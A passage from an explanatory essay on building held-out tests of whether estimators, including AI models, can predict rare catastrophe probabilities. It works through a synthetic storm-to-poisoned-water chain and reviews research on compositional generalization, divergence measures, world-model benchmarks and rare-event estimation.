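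The designer also has to decide whether two occurrences are the same step. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) tried to write rules for their language data that worked the same way in every context. A causal step should meet this standard too. If storms cause longer power cuts than damaged cables do, and longer cuts stop the cooling more often, then "a power cut stops the cooling" is too coarse. The designer could add the length of the cut as a variable, or make the two kinds of cut equally long.

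A further problem is that an estimator may guess an unseen step from similar ones. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider the fairness rule of Geiger and colleagues too strict for this reason. They trained small Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to translate sentences into logical notation. Phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared in training only as the object of a sentence, and the test used them as the subject. With few other kinds of noun phrase in the training data, the models got 1.7 per cent of the test sentences right. Accuracy rose to 92.4 per cent when the researchers added several other kinds, mostly as both subject and object, and made the data more varied in some other ways, although the tested phrases still never appeared as subjects in training.

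This is good evidence that a model can handle a case without having seen an example of it. It is weaker evidence that a model can do the same with causal steps, because the designers of a grammar can make all noun phrases follow the same pattern, while a new kind of tank may rupture at a different rate from ten familiar kinds. A test designer can still class such a step as unseen, but should record which similar steps the estimator saw, since they affect how impressive a correct answer is.

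Linguists also face a version of the grain problem. In some grammars, "on a mat" attaches to the whole phrase "a cat", and in others to "cat" alone. Moisio and colleagues could ignore this difference when they counted kinds of noun phrase, because the smaller unit never occurred outside a full noun phrase in their data. Similarly, a test designer can merge two causal steps that never occur apart in either the training data or the test.

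### When an analogy is enough

*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of why a new combination can be predictable. Someone who has never seen a peacock eat rice can picture it after seeing a chicken do so, because both birds have beaks and the combination of beak and rice is already familiar. Kong and colleagues model this with layers of hidden variables, in which broad concepts such as "peacock" influence narrower ones such as "beak", which in turn shape the image.

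They prove that a model can handle a new combination if, for every hidden variable, the values its direct causes can take in that combination lie within the values they could take in some training combination. Different variables can rely on different training combinations, so the model can learn about beaks and rice from chickens, and about colourful tails from peacocks. Under this condition, two models that agree on all the training combinations must also agree on the new one. The designer's check in the storm test follows the same logic.

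The inputs to a step have to be familiar in combination, not just one at a time. Suppose the chance of a rupture depends on both cooling and the age of the tank. Data on new tanks without cooling and old tanks with cooling do not establish how likely an old tank without cooling is to rupture. A step with one yes-or-no cause has two input combinations to cover, while a step with five such causes has 32. Kong and colleagues conclude more generally that new combinations are easier to handle when each variable has few direct causes.

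The proof assumes that each mechanism works in the same way wherever it operates. A second result, on how a model could discover the hidden variables from data, needs stronger assumptions:

- The observed data preserve all the information in the hidden variables.
- The hidden variables and their effects vary smoothly and in sufficiently different ways.
- Variables in the same layer do not directly influence one another.

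These assumptions are more plausible for pictures than for disasters. Accident records leave out many relevant conditions, and one exploding tank can set off the tank beside it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on influences within a layer is restrictive and suggest adding layers to represent them.

Their experiments also covered only image generation. On a benchmark of 1,065 detailed prompts, their system scored 79.3, against 74.9 for the best earlier system in the main comparison. The benchmark measures how well pictures match descriptions, so the result gives no direct evidence about probability estimates. The theory is more useful to a test designer as a list of conditions to build into a synthetic world.

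### Measuring the difference between training and test

Keysers and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far a test relies on new combinations. They split each example into elements, which they call atoms, and combinations of elements, which they call compounds. For causal chains, an element can be one step and a compound can be two consecutive steps. The measure compares how common each item is in the training set and in the test set:

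divergence = 1 − Σ *p*^*a* *q*^(1−*a*)

Here *p* is an item's share of the training set, *q* is its share of the test set, and Σ means the sum over all items. The divergence is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues calculate it separately for elements, with *a* = 0.5, and compounds, with *a* = 0.1.

The towns in version one never contain two consecutive steps, so we can't calculate shares for compounds from them. In a slightly different world, half the training chains run from a storm through a power cut to stopped water pumps, and half run from a flood through a power cut to stopped cooling. The test set swaps the endings.

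| Item | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| **Elements** | | |
| Storm cuts power | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flood cuts power | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Power cut stops pumps | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Power cut stops cooling | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Compounds** | | |
| Storm, then stopped pumps | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flood, then stopped cooling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Storm, then stopped cooling | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flood, then stopped pumps | 0 | 0.5 |

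Each of the four elements contributes 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.25 to the sum, so the element divergence is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1. Low element divergence with high compound divergence indicates a compositional holdout, which combines familiar steps in new ways.

The low value of *a* for compounds makes the measure sensitive to leaks. If each of the two test chains makes up 1 per cent of the training set, the compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.32. With *a* = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.86, even though the estimator would have been trained on both supposedly new combinations.

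Keysers and colleagues used the measure to split about 239,000 questions, each paired with a database query. They kept element divergence at or below 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.7. Three types of neural network that were standard in 2019 each translated at least 97 per cent of the questions into the correct query after a random split, but less than 20 per cent after these harder splits. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the measure to recordings of everyday actions, with verbs and nouns as the elements, and uses similar limits.

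### Why the average needs a step-by-step inventory

Element divergence can stay low when a step is missing from the training set, because it averages over many steps. If a test uses 100 equally common steps and the training set contains 99 of them in equal shares, the divergence is only 0.005. With three steps missing it is 0.015, still within the limit of 0.02. But if the hidden chain needs a missing step, the test is an unseen-step holdout.

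The measure can also give a false alarm. Suppose the training set contains all four steps of a hidden chain, plus four equally common steps that the test never uses. The element divergence is then 0.29, although training covers every step in the test. Moisio and colleagues found a related problem in experiments with simple commands. When they kept the test the same and added new kinds of words and structures to the training set, both divergences rose, but so did accuracy, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. A high value can mean that the test is less familiar or that the training set is more varied, and Moisio and colleagues conclude that the measure is too vague for general use.

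Keysers and colleagues used the average and also required every element in the test set to occur in the training set. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses a simpler requirement, that each element appear in training at least once. One appearance of a causal step is not enough to determine its probability, so a designer needs an inventory of the evidence for each step of the hidden chain.

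The table below shows such an inventory for the out-of-range version of the storm test. In this hypothetical example, the training data contain 1,000 cases of each cause, and effects follow at their true rates, except that short cooling failures rarely rupture a tank.

| Causal step | Cases in training | 95 per cent interval in the conditions needed | Does the step count as seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
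| Storm cuts power | 1,000 storms | 0.04 to 0.07 | Yes |
| Power cut stops cooling | 1,000 power cuts | 0.08 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Lost cooling ruptures a tank | 1,000 failures of up to two hours | None for a twelve-hour failure | No |
| Rupture poisons the water supply | 1,000 ruptures near water | 0.47 to 0.53 | Yes |

If the designer counts each case as one use of its step, the element divergence here is zero, because a two-hour failure and a twelve-hour failure count as the same element. The gap between them is visible only in the inventory.

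## Building a test from steps seen only separately

A designer who has an inventory of causal steps can build a compositional holdout in six stages. A *run* here means one simulated history of one town.

1. List every causal step in the synthetic world, with its true probability and all the variables that affect it.
2. Choose a chain of steps from an ordinary event to a catastrophe, and calculate the probability of the catastrophe from the rules of the world.
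3. Remove every training run that contains the chain.
4. Confirm that the remaining data still contain enough cases of each step, in the conditions the chain requires.
5. Train the estimator and ask it for the probability of each single step.
6. Ask it for the probability of the catastrophe given the ordinary event.

The third stage can spoil the data. Suppose the training data included a million storms in the test town. On average, 50,000 of them would cut the power, 5,000 would stop the cooling, 1,000 would rupture a tank and 500 would poison the water. If a designer deleted only those last 500 runs, the data would still contain 500 ruptures, none of which poisoned anything. This would give an estimator good evidence that ruptures in this town are harmless. The apparent probability that lost cooling ruptures a tank would also fall from 0.2 to 0.11 (500 in 4,500).

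*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of gap for systems that generate images. It adds a variable that records whether an example made it into the data, and examines what a model can still learn about a combination missing from the data, such as a peacock eating ice cream. The remaining data determine what the combination looks like if the two properties depend on separate features, but generally not if they share a feature, such as the beak. For properties that share a feature, the paper offers an approximation that assumes the missing examples are a tiny share of all examples and of the examples with each property. The deleted storm runs would fail a similar condition because, although they are only one in 2,000 of the storms, they are half of the ruptures.

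The designer can avoid the problem by removing towns based on their layout, before anything happens in them. Version one of the storm test removes from training every town that has a power-dependent store with full tanks beside a reservoir, so the chain cannot occur there and each step keeps its true probability.

For the fourth stage, the designer needs to know how sampling errors build up along the chain. If a step has probability *p* and the data contain *n* cases of its cause, the squared relative error of the estimate is about (1 − *p*)/(*np*), and the squared errors of the steps add. With 1,000 independent cases of each cause, the total is 0.019 + 0.009 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.033. The relative error of the product is the square root of this total, about 18 per cent, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.00035 to 0.00071. More than half of the total comes from the first step,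 because only about 50 of the 1,000 storms cut the power, so extra storms would reduce the error more than extra ruptures. Measuring the whole chain directly with the same precision would take about 60,000 storms.

The single-step questions in the fifth stage help explain a wrong final answer. If an estimator's answer for each of the four steps is 25 per cent too high, its answer for the whole chain will be about 2.4 times the true value, even if it combines the steps perfectly. The designer can compare the final answer with the product of the estimator's own four answers as well as with the ground truth. If the estimator is a language model, the designer should ask the single-step questions in a separate session, since a list of the four steps would reveal how to break up the problem.

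### Why the four probabilities multiply

Write *S* for the storm, *P* for the power cut, *C* for lost cooling, *R* for the rupture and *W* for poisoned water. In the test town the water can become poisoned only through this chain, so the rules of probability give:

Pr(*W* | *S*) = Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*C* | *S*, *P*) × Pr(*R* | *S*, *P*, *C*) × Pr(*W* | *S*, *P*, *C*, *R*)

The estimator cannot measure most of these terms, because no training town has both storms and a chemical store. It has to replace Pr(*C* | *S*, *P*) with the frequency from town B, where damaged cables cause the power cuts, and make similar replacements for the later steps. The result is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Four conditions justify the replacements:

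- Each step depends only on the event just before it, so the storm makes no further difference once the power is off.
- Each step works the same way in every town.
- Each step receives inputs within the range seen in training, including the length of the power cut.
- No two steps share a hidden cause.

The last condition can fail even when the probability for each step is correct. Suppose half of all chemical stores are badly maintained and the data do not show which ones. A power cut stops the cooling with probability 0.18 at a bad store and 0.02 at a good one, and lost cooling ruptures a tank with probability 0.36 at a bad store and 0.04 at a good one. If the training data sample both kinds equally at each step, the averages are still 0.1 and 0.2. But the same stores tend to fail at both steps, so the true probability for the chain is 0.00082, almost two-thirds higher than the product of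 the averages.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that some such conditions are unavoidable. It studies traffic scenes with varying numbers of signals, pedestrians and cars. For any set of observed scenes, two causal models can match on all of them but differ on a new scene. For example, in one model, a car tends to brake if any signal controlling it shows "walk" to pedestrians. In the other, two such signals cancel out. The models are identical as long as no car has more than one signal. If a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

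A further theorem shows that the data do settle the matter if the learner knows which variables affect which, no hidden cause links the variable in question to others, and that variable's direct causes take only values that also occurred for a similar object in the training scenes. These are close to the conditions for multiplying the storm probabilities. Simulations agreed with the theory. A neural network built on these assumptions made good estimates for cars in familiar situations but did badly on a car with two signals after training on a scene where no car had more than one. Adding a second training scene restored its accuracy.

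### When the storm also floods the pumps

Suppose that storms in the test town flood the backup pumps, which keep the cooling going during a power cut. A power cut caused by a storm now stops the cooling with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1. The true probability of the chain becomes 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003, or about one storm in 333. An estimator that combines the four training probabilities correctly still gives 0.0005, a sixth of the true figure.

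The designer may not have planned this, since in a detailed simulator the flooding could follow from a rule about rainwater written for another purpose. The check from the previous section reveals the problem. Changing the 0.6 to 0.3 or 0.9 would not change the training data, because town A has storms but no chemical store, and town B's power cuts happen in dry weather. The effect of a power cut on cooling with flooded pumps is therefore an unseen step, and the test is an unseen-step holdout mislabeled as a compositional one. The designer would conclude that the estimator had failed to combine steps when it had combined them correctly.

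Data on floods alone would not help, since flooded backup pumps do no harm while the mains power is on:

| Probability that the cooling stops | Pumps dry | Pumps flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power on | 0 | 0 |
| Power cut | 0.1 | 0.6 |

As with cooling and the age of the tank, data from three of these cells do not settle the fourth.

The designer can catch the mistake before the test begins by simulating 100,000 storms in the test town and comparing the number of poisonings with the roughly 50 expected from multiplying the training probabilities. If the pumps flood, there would be about 300. The designer can then locate the problem by checking how often each step occurs, since the cooling would stop after about 3,000 of the 5,000 power cuts instead of 500.

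The designer can repair the test by making the pumps waterproof or by adding a training town where storms flood the pumps during power cuts but the tanks are empty. The second repair is more realistic, as the flood at the Crosby chemical plant showed, but it makes the test easier because the first two steps now occur together in training.

### New pairings and connected support

In the milder version of the storm test, the estimator sees each pair of consecutive steps together. This protects against interactions between neighbouring steps, such as the flooded pumps, but not between steps further apart. If lightning also weakened the tanks, no training town would show it, because the town for the first pair of steps has no full tanks and the towns with full tanks have no storms.

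In version one, where every pair of steps is new, the estimator needs more than arithmetic because the training data cannot rule out an interaction between steps that never appeared together. A cautious estimator might reasonably raise or lower its answer to allow for one. A designer can make it more reasonable to assume no interaction by adding other complete chains to the training data, with different steps, whose probabilities equal the products of their steps' probabilities.

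An older result concerns how the training examples link up. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), one neural network, the teacher, generated tasks for another, the student. The teacher made each task by adding together a few of its modules, which are blocks of numerical weights. The student received examples of each task but not the modules behind it.

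In Schug and colleagues' example, the teacher has six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Every module appears in training, which they call compositional support, but the student still cannot be expected to solve a task that combines 1 and 6. A network can store the same knowledge with its internal units in a different order, and the student may use one order for modules 1 to 3 and another for modules 4 to 6. Adding a fifth kind of task, which combines 3 and 4, links the two groups and removes the problem. The training tasks then have *connected support*, meaning that a path of shared modules leads from any task to any other.

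Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every combination of modules. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. The proof assumes unlimited data and a student the same size as the teacher, and it does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the perfect fit. In their experiments, students trained on only one module per task did poorly on combinations, even though their training covered every module.

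Version one of the storm test also shows one step at a time, but its consecutive steps share an event, such as the power cut in towns A and B, unlike the isolated modules. The estimator can easily link the steps if the data use the same name for the event in both towns. If it receives raw sensor readings and the towns have different sensors, it may be unable to tell that the events are the same. A designer can check this by drawing a line between any two training towns that share a recognisable event and confirming that the towns in the chain form a single connected group.

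In the experiments by Schug and colleagues, the standard architectures failed on new combinations and oversized student networks did worse. Later work has been more encouraging. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger standard networks with more data do learn to handle new combinations, provided that the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well enough. Coverage seems to matter more than the amount of data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for image models and found that a greater variety of combinations helped, while more data alone did not.

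### AnyGoal: familiar states and actions in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in world models, which predict how an action will change an environment. A robot can plan by trying out actions in such a model first. The training data usually come from experts pursuing a goal, so certain actions nearly always accompany certain states. In the Push-T task, for example, an agent must push a T-shaped block to a target, and in the data an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it.

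A model can fit such data without learning what actions do. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model that ignores the action and predicts the result of the usual one makes no errors in training. Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this shortcut by replacing the recorded action with alternatives and measuring how much one model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in states where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. The storm test allows a similar shortcut, because an estimator can fit the training data by learning that storms never poison the water.

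*AnyGoal* tests the gap between two sets. The *joint support* contains the combinations of states and actions that occurred together in training. The *separate support* contains every possible combination of values that each occurred somewhere in training. The gap is everything in the separate support that is missing from the joint support. For Push-T, it includes moving away from the block in places where the expert always moved towards it. The test data must stay inside the separate support and include combinations from the gap.

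Nam and colleagues apply three checks to each factor, such as the position of the agent or the angle of the block:

- **Range:** at least 99 per cent of test values lie between the lowest and highest training values. Angles are exempt, because they wrap around.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** this measures how far a point lies from the training average, allowing for the spread of the data and the correlations in them. At least 95 per cent of test points must be closer than the most distant 1 per cent of training points.
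- **Density:** this estimates how crowded the training data are around a point. At least 95 per cent of test points must lie in regions at least as crowded as the cut-off for the sparsest 1 per cent of training points.

After every factor passed, a separate density check on the full combination of action, agent and objects measured how much each test overlapped with the joint support.

These checks suit robotics better than catastrophes. A test can pass them even if 5 per cent of its points lie in almost empty regions of the training data. The whole storm chain happens in only 0.05 per cent of storms, so its states could all lie in those regions. The designer of a catastrophe test should therefore apply the checks to the states along the hidden chain rather than to all the test data together.

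The benchmark has four original tasks and eight variants. The original tasks include TwoRoom, where an agent must pass from one room to another, Insert-Peg, where a robot arm must put a peg in a slot, and Cube, where an arm must pick up and move a cube. Four variants need only free movement, such as steering around the block in Avoid-T. The other four need contact with an object, such as pulling the peg out in Extract-Peg. Nam and colleagues tested five image-based world models: LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model, DINO-WM, DriftWorld and IRASim. They also tested three simpler predictors that receive the true positions and angles instead of images. They trained all eight only on the original tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful planning attempts for three of the image models and one of the predictors.

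| Task | Contact needed? | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom (original)** | No | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TR-Route | No | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Push-T (original)** | Yes | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | No | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Stack-T | Yes | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Push-T Antigoal | Yes | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg (original)** | Yes | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
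| Avoid-Peg | No | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | Yes | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| **Cube (original)** | Yes | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | No | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

On the four variants without contact, all three predictors with the true state did at least as well as on the original task, but some image models did far worse. DriftWorld, for example, fell from 43 per cent on Push-T to zero on Avoid-T. Part of the problem is reading the image, since familiar positions can combine into an unfamiliar picture. Image reading cannot be the whole explanation, because LeWorldModel also lost some of its success on TR-Route, where only the agent's position changes and every image is of a familiar kind.

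The predictors did worse on all four variants with contact, although they did not have to interpret images. Over five environment steps, the error of the predictor in the table was 52 to 940 times its error on the original task. The original errors were tiny, which can inflate these ratios. Another predictor's error fell on Cube-Diagonal, but only because its error on the original Cube task had been about 900 times that of the predictor in the table. The comparison also lacks a control in which models are trained on the variants, so some of the drop in planning success may reflect harder tasks.

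By the rule used here, Cube-Diagonal probably contains an unseen step, so a failure on it is weaker evidence that a model cannot recombine what it has learned. The gripper has to hold the cube by opposite edges instead of by its parallel faces, which Nam and colleagues call a "novel contact regime". The gripper's position and angle and the cube's position all pass the single-factor checks. But data on grasping faces may not determine what happens when a gripper closes on edges, just as data on dry pumps do not determine what happens when they flood.

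### When theory guarantees the right answer

Any guarantee for unseen combinations depends on some restriction on how causes work together. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general reason. If a learner has seen each value of each factor only once, its examples lie along a single line through a space of many dimensions, and countless functions agree on that line but differ everywhere else.

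The simplest useful restriction is that effects add up, so the outcome with two causes together is the outcome with the first alone plus the outcome with the second alone, minus the outcome with neither. For the flooded pumps this gives 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0.1, but the true value is 0.6. Brady and colleagues allow some interaction between different concepts, as long as it is simpler than the interactions within each concept. Their proofs cover cases where one factor changes the effect of another, but no third factor changes that interaction. They also assume that the outcome varies smoothly, and yes-or-no events such as a power cut do not.

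*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys several other restrictions that guarantees can depend on, including additive effects, interactions that follow a simple overall pattern, and interventions that shift only the averages of hidden factors.

Nam and colleagues prove a result for world models that also fits causal chains. They assume that each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, and that the same rules hold in training and in the test. The model must have learned each rule correctly for the training data, and must identify which regime applies, such as free movement or contact. As in the theorem of Kong and colleagues, the whole state can then be new as long as each rule's combination of inputs occurred in training. If the separate rules have errors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, the total error is at most √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + …). In the original storm test, each rule has one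 input and the condition holds. With flooding, the condition fails because the rule for cooling has two inputs, and a power cut and flooded pumps never occurred together in training.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that a learner can sometimes discover an interaction from data in which only one cause is ever active. One application is predicting the combined effect of two drugs from trials of each drug alone. The method assumes that the drugs interact through a weighted sum of their doses, and that random variation between patients adds to this sum before the body responds. A very sensitive patient on one drug may then respond like an average patient on two, so single-drug trials contain information about the combination. The outcome must also rise or fall steadily with the random variation. The paper reports good predictions on real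 drug combinations, although its neural networks do not enforce all of these assumptions. The method would not help the estimator with the flooded pumps, because flooding alone has no effect on the cooling and would therefore get no weight in the sum.

*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) gives the broadest guarantee. Its theorem concerns data produced by hidden factors, where each factor has a training set in which only that factor's average has shifted. A model trained on all the sets can generate data for any combination of shifts. With 20 factors, about 20 training sets would cover roughly a million combinations. Unlike many earlier theorems, this one applies to limited data and to a standard type of neural network.

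It assumes that the hidden factors are independent and follow bell curves, which excludes a shared cause such as bad maintenance. It also assumes that the process that turns factors into data neither merges different cases nor stretches the distances between them without limit. Aragam and colleagues measure success by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn the model's distribution into the true one. Leaving out a one-in-2,000 event would add to this measure only 0.0005 times the distance between that event and ordinary outcomes. Unless the event is enormously far from ordinary outcomes, a model could score very well and still give the catastrophe a probability of zero.

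## Building a test that needs a step never seen

The designer can hide a causal step completely just by removing every town that shows it, as version two of the storm test removes town C. Defining a good answer is then harder, because it depends on how much the remaining data reveal about the hidden step. The table shows four grades of novelty, each of which the designer can build by changing the tanks in the training data.

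| Grade | Tanks in the training data | Tanks in the test town |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar step out of range | Full tanks whose cooling fails for up to two hours | Full tanks whose cooling fails for twelve hours |
| New instance of a familiar type | Full tanks of ten chemicals, which rupture at different rates | Full tanks of an eleventh chemical |
| New type with indirect traces | Full tanks with vents that always release the pressure | Full tanks without vents |
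| New type with no traces | Only empty tanks lose their cooling | Full tanks |

In all four grades, lost cooling ruptures a tank in the test town with probability 0.2, and the whole chain has probability 0.0005. The training data determine the probabilities of the other three steps, which multiply to 0.0025. The estimator's answer should therefore be 0.0025 times its estimate of the rupture probability.

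### What the best possible estimator could infer

Suppose the chance of a rupture rises with the square of the time without cooling. If it is 0.2 after twelve hours, it is about 0.0056 after two hours and 0.0014 after one. With 10,000 failures of each length, the estimator's data would include about 56 ruptures after two hours and 14 after one. These counts fit a square law much better than a straight line through zero, which would give half as many ruptures after one hour as after two. Extrapolating the square law to twelve hours gives the right answer, while extrapolating a straight line from the two-hour rate would give a sixth of it.

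But a curve that fits the first two hours may not hold for the next ten. The chemical might stop heating up after three hours or start to boil after six. Without an assumption about the curve, we know only that a tank is at least as likely to rupture within twelve hours as within two. The probability of the whole chain could then be anything from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 400. The AI weather models that Sun and colleagues trained without the strongest cyclones also had to extrapolate beyond the range of their data.

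**New instance.** Suppose the rupture rates of the ten familiar chemicals are spread evenly from 0.02 to 0.38. If the eleventh chemical comes from the same source as the others, the best estimate for it is their average, 0.2, which happens to be correct in the test town. If the designer had picked a chemical with a rate of 0.02, the same careful reasoning would have given an answer ten times too high. One new chemical is therefore a poor test, and the designer should try many. The designer can also record a property, such as boiling point, that may let the estimator work out which chemicals are dangerous.

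**Indirect traces.** When the cooling fails in the training towns, the gauges show the pressure climbing until the vents open. A good estimator can infer that lost cooling strains a tank, and that a tank without a vent might burst. It cannot infer the 0.2, because no record shows how much pressure a tank can stand. If the designer added a town where overfilled tanks burst at recorded pressures, the data might be enough to work out both halves of the missing step. The test would then be compositional. A designer who wants an unseen step therefore has to check that the estimator cannot get the answer by combining the traces.

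A surprising result can also be a trace of a missing cause. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes an inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. This is unlikely even for a careless kitchen (about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion for a careful one), so she begins to suspect that the test strips are contaminated. Similarly, in the storm test, if a town had more ruptures than its vehicle accidents could explain, this would suggest a missing cause without identifying it.

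### Two worlds with the same data

In version two, the training data contain no traces of the hidden step. Consider two hypothetical worlds that differ in one rule. In the dangerous world, lost cooling ruptures a full tank with probability 0.2, and in the safe world it never does. The designer's check showed earlier that this rule has no effect on the training data, so any set of training data is equally likely in both worlds.

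An estimator that receives the same data in both worlds has no basis for producing different estimates. The true probability of poisoned water after a storm is 0.0005 in the dangerous world and zero in the safe one, so no method can be right in both, even with more data of the same kind.

Bayes's rule gives the same result. It starts from a *prior*, the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and updates it as follows:

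Pr(dangerous | data) / Pr(safe | data) = [Pr(dangerous) / Pr(safe)] × [Pr(data | dangerous) / Pr(data | safe)]

The last fraction equals 1, so the data don't change the odds. If these are the only two worlds considered and the dangerous one has prior *q*, the estimator should output 0.0005 × *q*. The value of *q* has to come from outside the training data.

Economists call this an identification problem, one that would remain even with unlimited data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends reporting every value that fits the data and some credible assumptions, instead of choosing one. In version two, the chance that lost cooling ruptures a tank could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of the chain lies between 0 and 0.0025. An upper limit of one storm in 400 could still help an official deciding whether to protect the tanks.

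That limit assumes that nothing else is missing from the data. If lightning might also rupture full tanks directly, the upper limit is much higher. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. A 2026 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the simpler example of someone who has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Depending on the hidden sides, the chance of rolling a star is anywhere from one in six to four in six. The brief recommends that analysts of AI risk express uncertainty in other ways besides a single probability.

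### A right answer needs a rule for making worlds

A held-out test usually requires a single number as its answer. The designer can make one number correct by stating how the worlds are made. Suppose a program generates worlds at random, and lost cooling is dangerous in three out of ten of them. The right answer to version two is then 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00015. The true figure in any one world is either 0.0005 or zero, but 0.00015 matches how often storms poison the water across all the worlds.

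If the program made lost cooling dangerous in only one world in a hundred, the right answer would be 0.000005, thirty times lower. The estimator's training data could be identical in both cases. Because the right answer depends on the program, the designer should publish the program's rules along with the test.

The designer also has to decide how much information about the program to give the estimator. Giving it the rules would test whether it can apply a given prior. If it instead trains on many worlds from the same program, full tanks will rupture in some of them. It could then learn the figure of three in ten, and the hidden step would become a new instance of a familiar type. If it gets no information about the program, a poor answer may mean only that its prior differs from the designer's.

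Testing language models requires extra care because their training text includes chemistry. Version two leaves traces there, even though the town records contain none. A designer can remove these traces by inventing a substance with an arbitrary rule, but the test then no longer rewards scientific knowledge, which people would use to assess an unfamiliar hazard in real life.

### Reserves based on past records

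An estimator without information about how the worlds were made has to set its own reserve probability. One method is to count the causes that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a safety office has records of 1,000 incidents, and 12 had a cause that appears nowhere else in the records. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the probability that the next incident will have a new cause at 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

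Of the 1,000 incidents, 12 each have a cause that would be new to someone who had only the other 999 records.

This method assumes that the incidents are independent and that the next one comes from the same source as the rest. The designer of a held-out test deliberately breaks the second assumption by removing a cause from the records and then asking about a place where that cause operates. The estimate also depends on how finely the records divide causes. An office that records "vehicle" as a single cause will have fewer one-off causes than an office that distinguishes vans from tractors.

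The estimate doesn't measure severity either. Most new causes might only blow a fuse. If one new cause in 500 poisons the water, the reserve for poisoning is 0.012 ÷ 500 = 0.000024 per incident, but the one-in-500 figure does not come from the records of one-off causes.

Better statistics cannot fully solve the problem. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the probability of a new cause to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution of causes. In their proof, the rarer causes come in pairs, and one member of each pair is three times as common as the other. Sometimes only one member of the rarest pair in the records appears, and the records don't show whether it is the more common one. Two distributions can then produce identical records, although a new cause is 1.4 times as likely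 under one as under the other.

The Good-Turing estimate works well when there are so many rare causes that the number of one-off cases keeps growing as records accumulate. It can fail when the probabilities of the causes fall off quickly. Even then, a method can succeed if the pattern is known, for example that each cause's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that estimating the probability of rare events may require assuming some structure. They extend the proof to measurements, so the same limit applies to estimating the chance that the next flood will be higher than any on record.

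Another way to set a reserve is to count the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose 1,000 full tanks had lost their cooling and none had ruptured. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every rupture rate as equally likely at the start, gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 for a rupture next time. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes Haldane's 1932 alternative, which starts with an even chance that the event never happens and uses Laplace's assumption only if it can happen. After 1,000 safe cases, the probability is 1 in 1,002 that tanks can rupture at all, and about 1 in a million that one ruptures next time.

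Both rules are reasonable, yet their answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. With no cases, as in version two, Laplace's rule gives a rupture probability of one-half and Haldane's gives one-quarter, so their answers for the whole chain are 0.00125 and 0.000625. Both are fairly close to the true value of 0.0005, but only by luck, because the rules would give the same answers in the safe world.

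### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian reasoners divide their belief among a list of hypotheses. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the list must cover every possibility. Reasoners can complete it with a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is the hypothesis that all the others are false.

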